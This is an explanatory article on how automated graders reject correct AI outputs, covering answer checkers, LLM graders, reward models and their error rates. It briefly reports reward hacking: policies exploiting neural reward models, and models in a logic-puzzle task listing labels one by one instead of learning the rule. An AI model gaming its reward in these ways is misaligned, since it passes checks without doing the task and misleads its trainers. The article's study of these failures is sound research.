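# False rejection of correct solutions by automated graders in AI training and evaluation

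## What an automated grader does and how it can be wrong

An automated grader is a program or a model that decides whether an AI system's output is correct. It can make a false rejection, which means marking a correct output wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, gives a simple example. The answer key for a mathematics problem contains "1/2" and the model answers "0.5". A grader that requires an exact string match marks the answer wrong, although the two numbers are equal.

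A grader takes in the task, the model's output and, in most cases, a reference to compare the output with. The reference is an answer key for a mathematics problem, a test suite for a program, a known fix for a security repair, and a list of known flaws for a code review. The grader returns a verdict, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Many researchers call a grader a "verifier" and a false rejection a "false negative". They use "false positive" for the opposite error, false acceptance, in which the grader marks a wrong output correct.

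These verdicts are used in both training and evaluation, as *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) points out. When a model is trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model, called the policy, produces several outputs, called rollouts, for the same prompt. The grader's verdict on each rollout becomes its reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make rollouts like the rewarded ones more likely. (GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, scores each rollout relative to the others for the same prompt.) In evaluation, the same sort of program grades a model's answers to a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, to produce an accuracy figure.

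False rejections are easier to correct in evaluation than in training. In an evaluation, a false rejection makes the published score too low, but anyone who kept the outputs can grade them again. In training, it may push the policy away from a correct answer long before anyone notices the error.

### Kinds of grader

Answer checkers extract the final answer from an output, standardise its notation and compare it with the answer key. Software tests run the model's program and check whether it behaves as required. Language-model graders read the output, usually alongside a reference, and judge it. Reward models learn from examples which outputs deserve a high score, then score new outputs.

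The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a training process that uses several of these. Rules check answers to mathematics problems that have a fixed result, and a compiler with test cases checks solutions to programming exercises. A learned reward model covers the rest. When a free-text reference answer exists, the reward model judges whether the response matches it, as a language-model grader does. For creative writing, which has no right answer, it scores the response without a reference. In practice, then, a single model can belong to two categories.

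### Counting the errors

Suppose a grader judges 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct. It rejects 60 of the correct ones and accepts no wrong one.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

The false-rejection rate (FRR) is the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, here 60 of 600, or 10%. The false-acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 0 of 400. Two older terms from the study of classifiers, recall and precision, partly overlap with these rates. Recall is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, here 540 of 600, or 90%, so FRR is one minus recall. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 540 of 540, or 100%.

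The table holds another percentage that looks much like FRR. Of the grader's 460 rejections, 60 are mistaken, which is 13%. FRR answers the question "if an answer is correct, how likely is the grader to reject it?" The 13% answers "if the grader rejected an answer, how likely is it that the answer was correct?" In symbols, with p for the share of answers that are correct:

share of rejections that are mistaken = FRR × p / (FRR × p + (1 − FAR) × (1 − p))

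The share of rejections that are mistaken depends heavily on p, the fraction of answers that are correct. If the same grader, with an FRR of 10% and an FAR of zero, grades a weak model that gets 200 of 1,000 answers right, it rejects 20 correct answers and 800 wrong ones, so about 2% of its rejections are mistaken. With a strong model that gets 900 right, it rejects 90 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, so about 47% are mistaken.

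Researchers do mix the two up, as they have with a figure from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). That study had a model answer the problems in a large mathematics dataset and checked the answers with Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker. Two language models then judged again the 226,000 responses that had a properly formatted answer but that the checker had marked wrong. Both judged 87,000 of them correct, or 38.5%. Like the 13% in the table, this is a share of rejections. But the paper's abstract says that over 38% of all model-generated responses suffer from false negatives. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) correctly describes the number in its text as a share of flagged responses, but calls it a rate of false negatives in a figure caption. Xin cites Cai and colleagues for "false-negative rates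 near 38%".

A rough calculation puts the checker's FRR at about 10%, far below 38%. The dataset has over 250,000 problems, and Xu and colleagues drew four responses to each, or about a million in all. The estimate assumes that the checker accepted everything outside the 226,000 and was right to. Some responses had no properly formatted answer and belong in neither group. Excluding them would raise the estimate, but they would have to make up well over half of the million to bring it to 38%. The confusion matters because Cai and colleagues propose a correction to the training update that takes FRR as its input, and someone who used 0.38 would be correcting for a much worse grader than the real one.

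Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, avoid the problem by reporting recall and explaining what it means. They report that rule-based checkers in mathematics have an average recall of 86%, so the checkers classify 14% of correct responses as incorrect.

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which answers are correct. The table stipulates that 600 are. In a real study, the number comes from human readers, a stronger model, or a computer on tasks where it can work out the truth, and any error in it affects the measured FRR. "Correct" also depends on what the designer wants to reward. Usually that is the right final answer, but Gupta and Joshi note that this is already a choice. If the designer wanted valid reasoning, a grader that accepts a right answer reached through flawed steps has made a false acceptance.

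### Random and systematic errors

Two graders with the same FRR can behave quite differently. Suppose one rejects a tenth of all correct answers at random, and the other rejects every correct answer that contains a decimal point. If 60 of the 600 correct answers in the table contain one, both graders have an FRR of 10%.

The lottery makes random errors, meaning that every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected. The decimal-point rule makes systematic errors, which depend on the form of the output. A policy can't change the FRR under the lottery, but under the decimal-point rule it can reduce the FRR to zero by writing fractions, without any change to the grader.

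Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random from systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They built both into a grader for arithmetic problems, where they could compute the true verdict. To create random errors, they flipped verdicts with a fixed probability. To create systematic errors, they made the grader reject correct answers that used a particular piece of mathematical typesetting or, in an extreme case, every correct answer in English. Random error rates stay constant through training, but systematic error rates can change because the policy may learn to trigger or avoid the errors. An FRR measured before training therefore depends on the outputs graded as well as the grader, and it may not hold a few hundred steps later.

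Much of the theory nonetheless assumes random errors because they make the mathematics tractable. Cai and colleagues give each grader one fixed FRR and one fixed FAR for all prompts and responses, but they acknowledge that real errors can depend on content, which would break this assumption. A rule-based checker's errors must usually depend on content, because a program that rejects "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2" will do so every time.

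### Where an error can enter

A false rejection can come from the reference, the extraction of the answer, the comparison, or the environment where the grader runs. Gupta and Joshi give a similar list, but their fourth item is access that lets the policy tamper with the grader, which leads to false acceptance more than to false rejection.

Even the most capable comparison method cannot make up for a wrong reference answer, and neither can a change in how the policy writes its answers. The same is true of an incomplete reference, such as a key that lists only one of an equation's two solutions. A test suite can also require something that the task never mentioned. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, reports a case from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks on a computer. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it,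 but the tests look for it at one particular path, a working script saved anywhere else fails.

Before comparing answers, the grader has to extract the model's answer from its output, which is typically a page of reasoning. Designers usually tell the model to put its final answer in a set place, often inside a "box" command from the typesetting language LaTeX, and the grader reads only what is there. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training method that gives a separate reward for following the required format, weighted equally with the reward for accuracy. If a model writes the right number in its last sentence but omits the box, the grader finds no answer to compare. Whether that is a false rejection depends on whether the format was part of the task. Xin addresses this by recording each checker's stated functions, and does not count rejecting a boxed answer as a defect if extracting boxed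 answers is not one of them.

The comparison step can treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Cai and colleagues give the similar case of 12/36 against a key of 1/3, which a checker can settle by arithmetic. Other pairs require knowledge of the question. Huang and colleagues mention "3 hours" against "180 minutes", and 0.5π against 90°, which are equal only if the first is in radians. Rounding is harder still, because no rule of mathematics determines how many digits are enough. Anthropic describes a grader that penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". A tolerance wide enough to accept the rounded figure will also accept some wrong ones.

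Last, a grader can fail to return a verdict because it crashes, exceeds its time limit, or cannot parse an expression. Xin insists on keeping these execution failures separate from rejections, and one of the four checkers in her audit shows why. It never rejected a rewritten but equivalent answer that it managed to judge. All its failures on correct answers were missing verdicts, so adding equivalence rules would not fix them. But if the training code turns a missing verdict into a reward of zero, the policy receives the same reward as for a rejection.

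The environment can also cause an attempt to fail before grading starts. Anthropic warns that leftover files or a shortage of memory can make many trials fail together for reasons unrelated to the model. A failure that prevents the model from producing a correct output is not strictly a false rejection, but both look like wrong answers in the score.

### Why designers accept strict graders

Cost is one reason for designers to hesitate before using a more lenient grader to reduce false rejections. Xu and colleagues ran a fairly small training experiment that required 480,000 verdicts, with 5,000 questions, eight rollouts per question and 12 passes through the data. String comparison can produce that many verdicts for almost nothing, but they call it economically infeasible to use large language models for the same work.

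Rule-based graders also give the same verdict each time they grade the same answer, whereas a language model may not. Anthropic lists speed, low cost, objectivity and ease of debugging among the strengths of graders written as code. It recommends them where possible, though it notes that they are "brittle to valid variations".

The main reason to grade with strict rules is that they are hard for a policy to game. DeepSeek's researchers used no neural reward models for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* because they had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the policy finds outputs that earn a high reward without doing the task. Retraining the reward model to fix each exploit would have taken more computing power and complicated the process. Rule-based checkers give the policy much less to exploit. Huang and colleagues measured a precision above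 99% for three popular ones, so an answer that passes is almost certainly right.

This protection is limited because a grading rule resists gaming only if it tests what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi cite a set of logic puzzles in which the model was supposed to discover a general rule, but the checker looked only at the model's predicted labels. The trained models began listing labels one by one instead of finding the rule.

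Still, preferring strictness is defensible for answers with a definite key, and Gupta and Joshi call it sound. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, false rejections mostly delayed learning, while false acceptances that the policy could trigger left the policy stuck at a lower level or ruined it. But they also point out that if a grader rejects every answer from some domain, correct or not, the policy gets no useful signal there, and further training cannot make up for that.

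## Checking final answers with rules

A rule-based checker grades a math solution in about six steps. It finds the final answer, cleans up the text and parses it into a mathematical expression. Then it compares the expression with the answer key, first as text, then as a number, and finally by algebra. Few checkers have all six steps. An answer that passes any comparison usually counts as correct, so a false rejection means that either every comparison failed or an earlier step damaged the answer.

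### The steps from output to verdict

A checker looks for the final answer in a set place, usually a LaTeX box, and checkers differ in what else they recognise. When Xin put "The answer is" in front of correct answers, three checkers accepted between 28% and 49% of them. She doesn't call the rejections defects, because some checkers' developers never claimed to support answers inside sentences. But if a training run uses such a checker on sentences, the model still gets no reward for the correct answers the checker rejects.

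**Tidying the text.** Next, the checker removes differences that don't affect meaning, such as extra spaces or the choice between the LaTeX fraction commands `\frac` and `\dfrac`, which differ only in the size of the printed result. If the checker has no rule for a harmless difference, that difference remains when the answers are compared. Xin found that Math-Verify, a widely used open-source checker from the AI company Hugging Face, accepted the LaTeX for one half but rejected the same LaTeX with a full stop after it.

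**Parsing.** A parser converts the answer string into a structure that a computer can calculate with, and it can lose part of the answer in the process. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, found that the checker released with the Qwen2.5 models dropped the exponent from a boxed a², leaving a. If the answer key keeps its exponent, the checker rejects the correct answer a². If the same parser also drops the exponent from the key, the checker accepts a² but also wrongly accepts a.

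**Comparing as text.** If the model's answer and the answer key are identical strings, the grader can accept the answer without doing any mathematics. This check settles many cases with very little computation, but it rejects a correct answer that lists the same items in a different order. Xu and colleagues give the example of an equation whose key is "-6,-8,-10" and a model that answered "-10, -8, -6".

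**Comparing as numbers.** Many checkers accept a number within a small tolerance of the key. In one problem that Xu and colleagues collected, two people work together on a job that would take one of them 12 days alone and the other 14. The exact time they need is 84/13 days, or about 6.4615, but the key gives 6.46, a difference of about 0.024%. A checker with a tolerance of 0.01% would reject the exact answer because the key is rounded.

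**Comparing by algebra.** Finally, the checker can subtract one expression from the other, simplify, and check whether the result is zero. This shows that 12/36 equals 1/3. It doesn't work for "k < -5" and the interval (-∞, -5), another pair from Xu and colleagues, because an inequality is a condition on a variable and an interval is a set of numbers, so the checker can't subtract one from the other. It needs a separate rule to convert between them. Huang and colleagues found that a model's answer of n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24 was rejected even though it was equivalent to the key. The key gave this number of combinations as C with a subscript n and a superscript 4, which, read literally, is a variable called C raised to the fourth power.

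These steps can damage the key as much as the answer. He and colleagues settled on a routine that parses the model's answer with Math-Verify, compares the resulting string with the key, and runs the library's full comparison only if the strings differ. Before the full comparison, they wrap the key in a LaTeX box, even though it is already a bare answer. They call this crucial because parsing the key without the box can change the mathematical expression.

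### Testing checkers with answers that must be correct

To measure how often checkers fail in these ways, a researcher needs answers that are certainly correct. Xin's September 2026 audit creates them by rewriting answer keys in ways that cannot change their meaning. The checker then compares each rewrite with the original. Any rejection is a false rejection, so no human or stronger model has to judge the answers.

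Xin applied 43 transformations to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. About 3,000 of the answers come from existing mathematics datasets. She generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals make up only 0.1% of the answers in those datasets, too few to test. Some transformations change the meaning to test for false acceptance. Others add a box, a unit or introductory words, and she reports those results separately.

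Two of the four checkers are configurations of Math-Verify. The default one reads LaTeX, and the other reads only plain expressions. The third is a string normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project, which cleans up the text and compares it. The fourth is a cascade that tries an exact text match, then a numerical comparison with a tolerance of 0.01%, then algebra with SymPy, a free library for symbolic mathematics. Xin scores each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle.

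| Checker | Rewrites scored | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Three-stage cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX (default) | 31,266 | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

The string normaliser uses the least mathematics of the checkers and has the highest acceptance rate, but its score excludes sets and unreduced fractions, which it doesn't claim to handle and always rejected. Xin describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a spread on identical inputs, but the second column shows that the inputs differ. Adding the excluded answers back, using Xin's own counts, lowers the string normaliser's acceptance rate to about 87%, level with the cascade, and the plain-expression configuration's to about 42%. On identical inputs, the spread is therefore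 slightly wider than Xin reports, but the string normaliser has no lead.

Xin also repeated the calculation without the answers she had generated. Acceptance then ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, so the generated answers don't explain the spread. She writes that the ordering stays the same, but the cascade now accepts slightly more answers than the string normaliser (88.3% against 87.8%).

The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of all 31,266 pairs. These disagreements include rewrites that the plain-expression configuration was never meant to read, and choosing the configuration carefully would avoid many of them. But, as Xin points out, published results almost never state the configuration, so a reader who knows only that a laboratory used Math-Verify can't tell which of two very different checkers it used. She recommends reporting the checker, its version, its extraction settings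 and the software it ran on.

#### Full stops and line breaks

Before Xin's audit, the best-known figure came from a Hugging Face guide. According to Xin, the guide reports that a standard evaluation program accepts only about 94% of its own answer keys when it compares each key with itself, and attributes this to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. Xin, however, found that whitespace and punctuation account for 93.0% of the false rejections by Math-Verify's default configuration and 74.1% of those by the plain-expression one. A full stop or a line break at the end of the answer was often enough to cause a rejection. The default configuration handled some mathematical differences well, accepting all 2,062 unreduced fractions.

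Whitespace and punctuation rewrites account for 93.0% of the failures partly because they make up half of the audit. The default configuration rejected 37.2% of these 15,704 rewrites and 37.5% of the 634 rewritten sets, but sets contribute only 3.8% of the failures because there were so few of them. A different mix of rewrites would have produced a different split, while the rates within each category depend less on the mix. A few lines of code could largely stop the checker from rejecting correct answers over spacing and punctuation.

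#### Rejections and missing verdicts

Xin gave each comparison five seconds and counted crashes and time-outs as missing verdicts. Counting them as rejections would make some checkers look better than they are. For example, a checker that crashes on every input would have a false-acceptance rate of zero.

Whenever the cascade checker failed, it returned no verdict. Its parser failed on every unreduced fraction and every set. Xin concludes that the cascade and the string normaliser fail for opposite reasons.

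However, the two checkers lose nearly the same number of correct answers. Where both returned a verdict, they disagreed on only 0.4% of pairs, and Xin's totals imply that the string normaliser rejected almost every pair on which the cascade returned no verdict. If the training code turns a missing verdict into a reward of zero, the two checkers would give nearly the same rewards for these rewrites. The cascade's extra mathematical checks saved about a hundred answers out of more than 31,000 from rejection.

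#### When a tolerance accepts wrong answers

The cascade's numerical step also accepts some wrong answers. Its tolerance is 0.01% of the key, so the permitted error grows with the size of the number. The permitted error reaches 1 at a key of 10,000, so the cascade accepts 10,001 for that key but rejects 10,000 for a key of 9,999. When Xin tested answers that were off by one, the cascade rejected all of them for keys below 10,000 and accepted all 206 for keys of 10,000 or more. Its acceptance rate across all sizes was 16.0%. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

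The same tolerance would reject 84/13 days when the key is 6.46. It is too tight for a rounded measurement and too loose for a large whole number, so changing the percentage would reduce one error but increase the other. A person would consider whether the answer should be a count or a measurement, but the cascade compares only the answer and the key.

### What the checker rejected in real responses

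Constructed rewrites prove that a checker makes mistakes, but Xin acknowledges that models don't produce full stops, line breaks and sets in the proportions she tested. Xu and colleagues used real responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, and found that 38.5% of Prime Verifier's 226,000 rejections were mistaken.

Two models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, judged the rejected answers with access to the question and the answer key. Xu and colleagues then read a random sample of 200 answers whose rejections the models had overturned, and agreed with the models on 199. The exception was missing part of its solution.

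Xu and colleagues told the two models to look for false negatives and gave them four worked examples, all of which showed correct answers. This may have encouraged leniency, which is why the manual check matters. It confirmed 199 of 200 answers, so there is little sign that leniency inflated the count. But the sample included only answers that both models had accepted, so the check can't be used to estimate how many correct answers remain among the other 139,000, and 38.5% is probably too low, if anything.

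About 95,000 questions had at least one rejected response, and for 40,000 of them at least one of the rejected responses was correct. The problem was worst in CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school problems, where more than half of the rejections were mistaken.

Xu and colleagues sorted the causes of false rejection into seven classes with 31 subclasses, using Grok-3-mini to assign the labels. Differences in ordinary-language wording were the most common cause. For one problem, the answer key was "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Another problem was whether a clock that is a minute slow or one that has stopped shows the correct time more often. The key was a full sentence, and the model answered "stopped". Formatting differences came second, such as "N=n" against "n". Notation differences came third, such as intervals written as inequalities, or 1 ± √19 against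 the two solutions listed separately.

Punctuation is the largest class of failures in Xin's audit, while language is the largest in the audit by Xu and colleagues. The results are compatible because Xin's method only uses rewrites that are certain to keep the meaning. It leaves out the language failures because a paraphrase in English might change the meaning.

A few of these examples are debatable, such as counting 1.3% as correct when the key says 1.27%, or 18.8 when the key says 18.8°. Whether those answers deserve a reward depends on what the question asked for. A strict examiner could reasonably reject 1.3% if the question had specified two decimal places. The number of false rejections therefore depends a little on how much rounding and omission the designer accepts.

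### Recall by checker and dataset

Huang and colleagues measured recall by collecting responses to questions from four mathematics datasets and having OpenAI's GPT-4o decide which were correct. Two people checked 1,000 of its labels, 200 of them from a fifth dataset on general science, and agreed with it closely. Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The table gives the recall of three checkers on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The checker from verl, a software framework for reinforcement learning, mostly compares strings, while the other two parse LaTeX.

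| Dataset | verl | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepScaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 35% | 58% | 47% |

Huang and colleagues give an average recall of 86% for rule-based checkers in mathematics, or an FRR of 14%. This matches only the average for verl, the simplest of the three programs. Qwen-Math and Math-Verify, which parse LaTeX, have average recalls of 92% and 93%, so their FRRs on these datasets are 8% and 7%, about half the quoted figure.

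Recall also fell as the models that wrote the answers became stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving problems that weaker ones can't, because the answers to those problems are more often of a kind that rules misjudge. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so if the trend has continued, the same checkers would do worse on current models' answers.

#### Outside mathematics

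The last row of the table shows how poorly rules work in other subjects. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, built that row's dataset from web questions on physics, chemistry, finance and other fields. They also ran a checker based on Math-Verify on 50,000 answers that Gemini-2.0-Flash, a Google model, had judged correct, and it accepted 22.2% of them.

Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify accepted 47% of correct answers, more than twice the share found in the other study. The two studies used different samples of answers and different models to decide what was correct, which may explain the whole gap. Even at 47%, the checker rejects about half of all correct answers.

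Lists and free text caused the most trouble in Ma and colleagues' sample. A checker can also reject a correct multiple-choice answer if the model writes out the text of the option and the key gives only its letter. In one physics question about the work done in pushing a box, the key was 4.9 J and the model answered 4.9 N·m. The checker rejected the answer, although a joule is a newton-metre. In another question, about two partial pressures, the key was "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr", and the model gave both values in a sentence, with the second as 26.32.

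#### Choosing between checkers

He and colleagues compared five checkers before training their own models. They dropped the Qwen2.5 checker because of the lost exponents, and PRIME's because it occasionally stalled. They ran the other three on responses from an earlier stage of their project and inspected the results by hand. The original checker for the MATH dataset and the one from the DeepScaleR project both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected more answers than Math-Verify, which they chose. They warn that Math-Verify can still make mistakes on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

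Their reason for dropping the Qwen2.5 checker seems to conflict with the table above, where Qwen's checker performs about as well as Math-Verify in mathematics and better in general science. The two teams may have used different versions, or a bug that stands out in a small sample may affect few answers overall. Either way, inspecting a handful of outputs is a good way to find bugs but doesn't reliably show which checker is more accurate overall.

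The code around a library can matter as much as the library itself. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested rule-based checkers on 750 responses to HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems from Xu and colleagues. Each problem had caused at least one false rejection by Prime Verifier, so checkers recognise a far smaller share of correct answers on this set than they would on a typical dataset. An older checker in verl recognised 10.1% of the correct answers. The Math-Verify library's own parsing and comparison functions recognised 38.6%, and a verl module called `math_verify` recognised 68.4% and accepted no wrong answers.

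If that module builds on the library, as its name suggests, 30 percentage points of recall came from how it prepares the answer and the key. One example of such preparation would be putting the key in a box, which He and colleagues found to be necessary. Tao and colleagues attribute some of the library's failures to mismatched orderings, such as when a list is compared with a set.

### Why no set of rules is complete

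Many of these failures are easy to fix. Rules can strip a final full stop, sort a list of solutions, or turn intervals into inequalities. Huang and colleagues note that writing such rules takes time and expertise, and that even careful sets miss unusual cases. More effort would reduce these failures but can't eliminate them, for two reasons.

Every number can be written in infinitely many ways: one half is also 0.5, 2/4 and the sine of 30°. No program can list them all, so checkers use algebra to reduce two expressions to a common form. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide, for every expression built from a variable, the rational numbers, π, ln 2, sine, the exponential function and absolute value, whether it equals zero everywhere. Two expressions are equal exactly when their difference is zero, so no algorithm can decide equality for all of them either. Answers to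 school problems rarely come near this limit, and in practice checkers fail much earlier because they run out of time or cannot parse the answer.

The second reason is far more common, and algebra can't fix it. Suppose the key is "(2, 3)" and the model answers "(3, 2)". The answer is right if the question asks for the two solutions of an equation, but wrong if it asks for a point on a graph. A checker that receives only the answer and the key must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them, however many rules it has.

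The audits contain many answers whose meaning depends on the question. In Ma and colleagues' physics question, 4.9 N·m is a correct amount of work, but newton-metres also measure torque, so the same answer would be read differently in a question about torque. Xu and colleagues list "3,14" as a correct answer when the key is "3.14", since many countries write decimals with a comma, but in other contexts "3,14" is a list of two numbers.

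A new rule can therefore remove a false rejection on one question and create a false acceptance on another. Sorting every list before comparing would accept the equation's solutions in any order, but it would also accept the wrong point on the graph. A designer can reduce this problem by storing the type of answer with the key, so that the checker sorts sets but not coordinates. This works for types of answer that someone anticipated, but does little for an answer like "stopped", which is correct only because of how the question about the clocks was phrased.

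Designers often avoid the difficulty by choosing questions that suit the checker. He et al. used Math-Verify to extract answers from the written solutions to their candidate problems, and kept a problem only if the extracted answer matched the dataset's. Then they had the models attempt each remaining mathematics problem 16 times and discarded those with no attempt marked correct, about 21% of the problems for each of two models. This filter cannot distinguish a problem that is too hard from one whose correct answers the checker always rejects, so it discards both.

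Filtering of this kind makes training more reliable, but it can also make a grader's recall look better on a popular training dataset than on the questions people actually ask. Xu and colleagues object that it keeps hard-to-grade problems out of both training and evaluation, so models get little practice on them and benchmarks provide little evidence of how well models would do on them.

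## Language models and reward models as graders

A rule-based checker uses only the answer and the key, but a language model can also use the wording of the question to decide whether to accept the answer. Some designers prompt a general-purpose model to compare the answer with the key, while others train a smaller model to do only that. A reward model scores an answer without comparing it with a key.

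### How each design reaches a verdict

With a general-purpose model, the grading program fills in a template with the question, the key and the policy's answer, and adds an instruction to judge whether the answer is correct. The model usually writes some reasoning and ends with a word such as "Correct" or "Incorrect", which the program converts to 1 or 0. Nobody has to write rules for intervals, units or word order, but the model can reach its length limit before it gives a verdict. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) count such an output as half an acceptance in *Variation in Verification*.

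Sometimes there is no answer key, for example when a program generates many solutions to a new problem and has to pick out the correct ones. The grader then has to work out whether a solution is right, which is usually much harder than comparing its answer with a key.

Running a large model for every verdict in a training run takes a lot of compute, so Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model with only 1.5 billion parameters, as a grader. For training data, they reused answers that Gemini-2.0-Flash had written while they were building their dataset, along with judgements of whether those answers were correct. The grader takes the question, the answer key and the short answer extracted from the policy's response, then writes some reasoning followed by "true" or "false".

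This grader can't recover a correct answer that the extraction step missed. In Ma and colleagues' training runs, a response with no recognisable final answer received −0.5, even if it contained the right number. An accepted answer received 1, minus up to 0.5 if its length differed from the key's. A correct answer in a full sentence could be accepted but receive only half the reward of a short one.

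Two other teams trained graders of this kind. For *xVerify*, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning models' long responses to difficult questions with objective answers. GPT-4o and human annotators labelled the responses over several rounds, and the team trained models of several sizes on the labelled data. Liu and colleagues (2025) trained *CompassVerifier*, a family of graders for both benchmark scoring and training rewards. They argue that prompting a general model requires a new prompt for each task and that the results are sensitive to variations in the output.

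A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x, y). It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which is marked as better. Tao and colleagues give the standard loss, which training tries to make small:

loss = −log σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse))

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the better response's score rises above the other's. To turn the score into a verdict, the designer picks a threshold and accepts every response whose score reaches it.

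The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same question. Adding 5 to every score on one question would leave the loss unchanged, so this training doesn't ensure that a score of 4 means the same thing on two different questions. Using a single threshold for all questions relies on scores being comparable across them.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a reward model gives five correct answers scores of 9, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five wrong answers scores of 7, 5, 3, 1 and 0. With a threshold of 2, it accepts all the correct answers but also three wrong ones, so the FRR is 0% and the FAR is 60%. A threshold of 6 accepts only one wrong answer but rejects two correct ones, so the FRR is 40% and the FAR is 20%. A threshold of 8 rejects every wrong answer but also three correct ones, so the FRR is 60% and the FAR is 0%. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because some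 wrong answers score higher than some correct ones.

Tao and colleagues measured this trade-off for AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, on the same 750 responses to hard-to-grade problems that they used to test rule-based checkers. The table also includes Ma and colleagues' grader and the best of the rule-based checkers, verl's `math_verify` module.

| Grader | FRR | FAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
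| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | 8.3% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 3 | 15.8% | 33.5% | 75.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 5 | 26.2% | 23.9% | 74.9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | 37.6% | 18.1% | 71.9% |
| Ma and colleagues' grader | 50.5% | 6.3% | 70.9% |
| Best rule-based checker | 31.6% | 0.0% | 83.7% |

With a threshold of 1, the reward model rejects far fewer correct answers than the rule-based checker, but it accepts nearly half of the wrong ones. With a threshold of 7, it rejects more correct answers and accepts more wrong ones than the rule-based checker.

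About half of the 750 responses were correct, which makes the low threshold look better than it would with a weaker policy. If only a tenth were correct and the error rates stayed the same, then out of every 1,000 responses, a threshold of 1 would accept 92 correct answers and 418 wrong ones, so more than four in five rewards would go to wrong answers.

An error rate for a reward model therefore means little unless the threshold is also given. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (*Noise-corrected GRPO*, 2025) treat a reward model as a noisy channel that flips the true verdict with some probability, and they estimate its two flip rates from data. Gupta and Joshi report their estimates for AceMath-7B-RM as an FRR of 39.2% and an FAR of 2.0%. The FRR is close to what Tao and colleagues found at a threshold of 7, but the FAR is about a ninth of theirs.

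The choice of wrong answers may explain much of that gap. According to Gupta and Joshi, the wrong answers in El Mansouri and colleagues' test were synthetic corruptions, which may be easier to spot than the plausible mistakes models make. The 2.0% is therefore a less reliable guide to training than the 39.2%, which doesn't depend on how the researchers produced the wrong answers.

### How much these graders recover

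The best-known evidence for trained graders comes from Ma and colleagues, who tested theirs on 50,000 answers that Gemini-2.0-Flash had judged correct. Their grader accepted 78.7% of the answers, while a checker based on Math-Verify accepted 22.2%. The gap was especially large in physics and engineering, where answers take many forms, and smaller in economics, where more of the questions are multiple choice.

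One question asked for the equation of a line in space. The answer key was "x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t", and the model answered "4 + 8t, 1 + 2t, 17 − t". The rule-based checker rejected this answer because it lacked the letters x, y and z, while the trained grader accepted it. The trained grader also accepted 4.9 N·m where the key was 4.9 J, and an answer that gave the two partial pressures in a sentence. The rule-based checker had rejected both.

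The grader's 78.7% agreement with Gemini is hard to interpret for two reasons. The grader was trained on Gemini's answers and the accompanying judgements, so the score partly reflects how well it imitates Gemini. The test also contained no answers that Gemini had judged wrong, so a grader that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

On Tao and colleagues' test, which included wrong answers, the same grader accepted only 49.5% of the correct ones, fewer than the best rule-based checker. The problems also differed, because Ma and colleagues had removed mathematics below university level from their dataset and did not focus on olympiad problems, which make up nearly half of Tao and colleagues' set. A trained grader can evidently recover many answers on the kind of question it was built for and still do worse than well-configured rules on other kinds.

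Chen and colleagues report that even their smallest model, with half a billion parameters, outperformed every method they compared except GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o helped to label the data, the comparison may favour it. Still, the result suggests that comparing two answers doesn't require a large model. Small graders are practical for training because they need little compute, though a better grader does not always produce a much better policy.

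### A misread result on MATH-500

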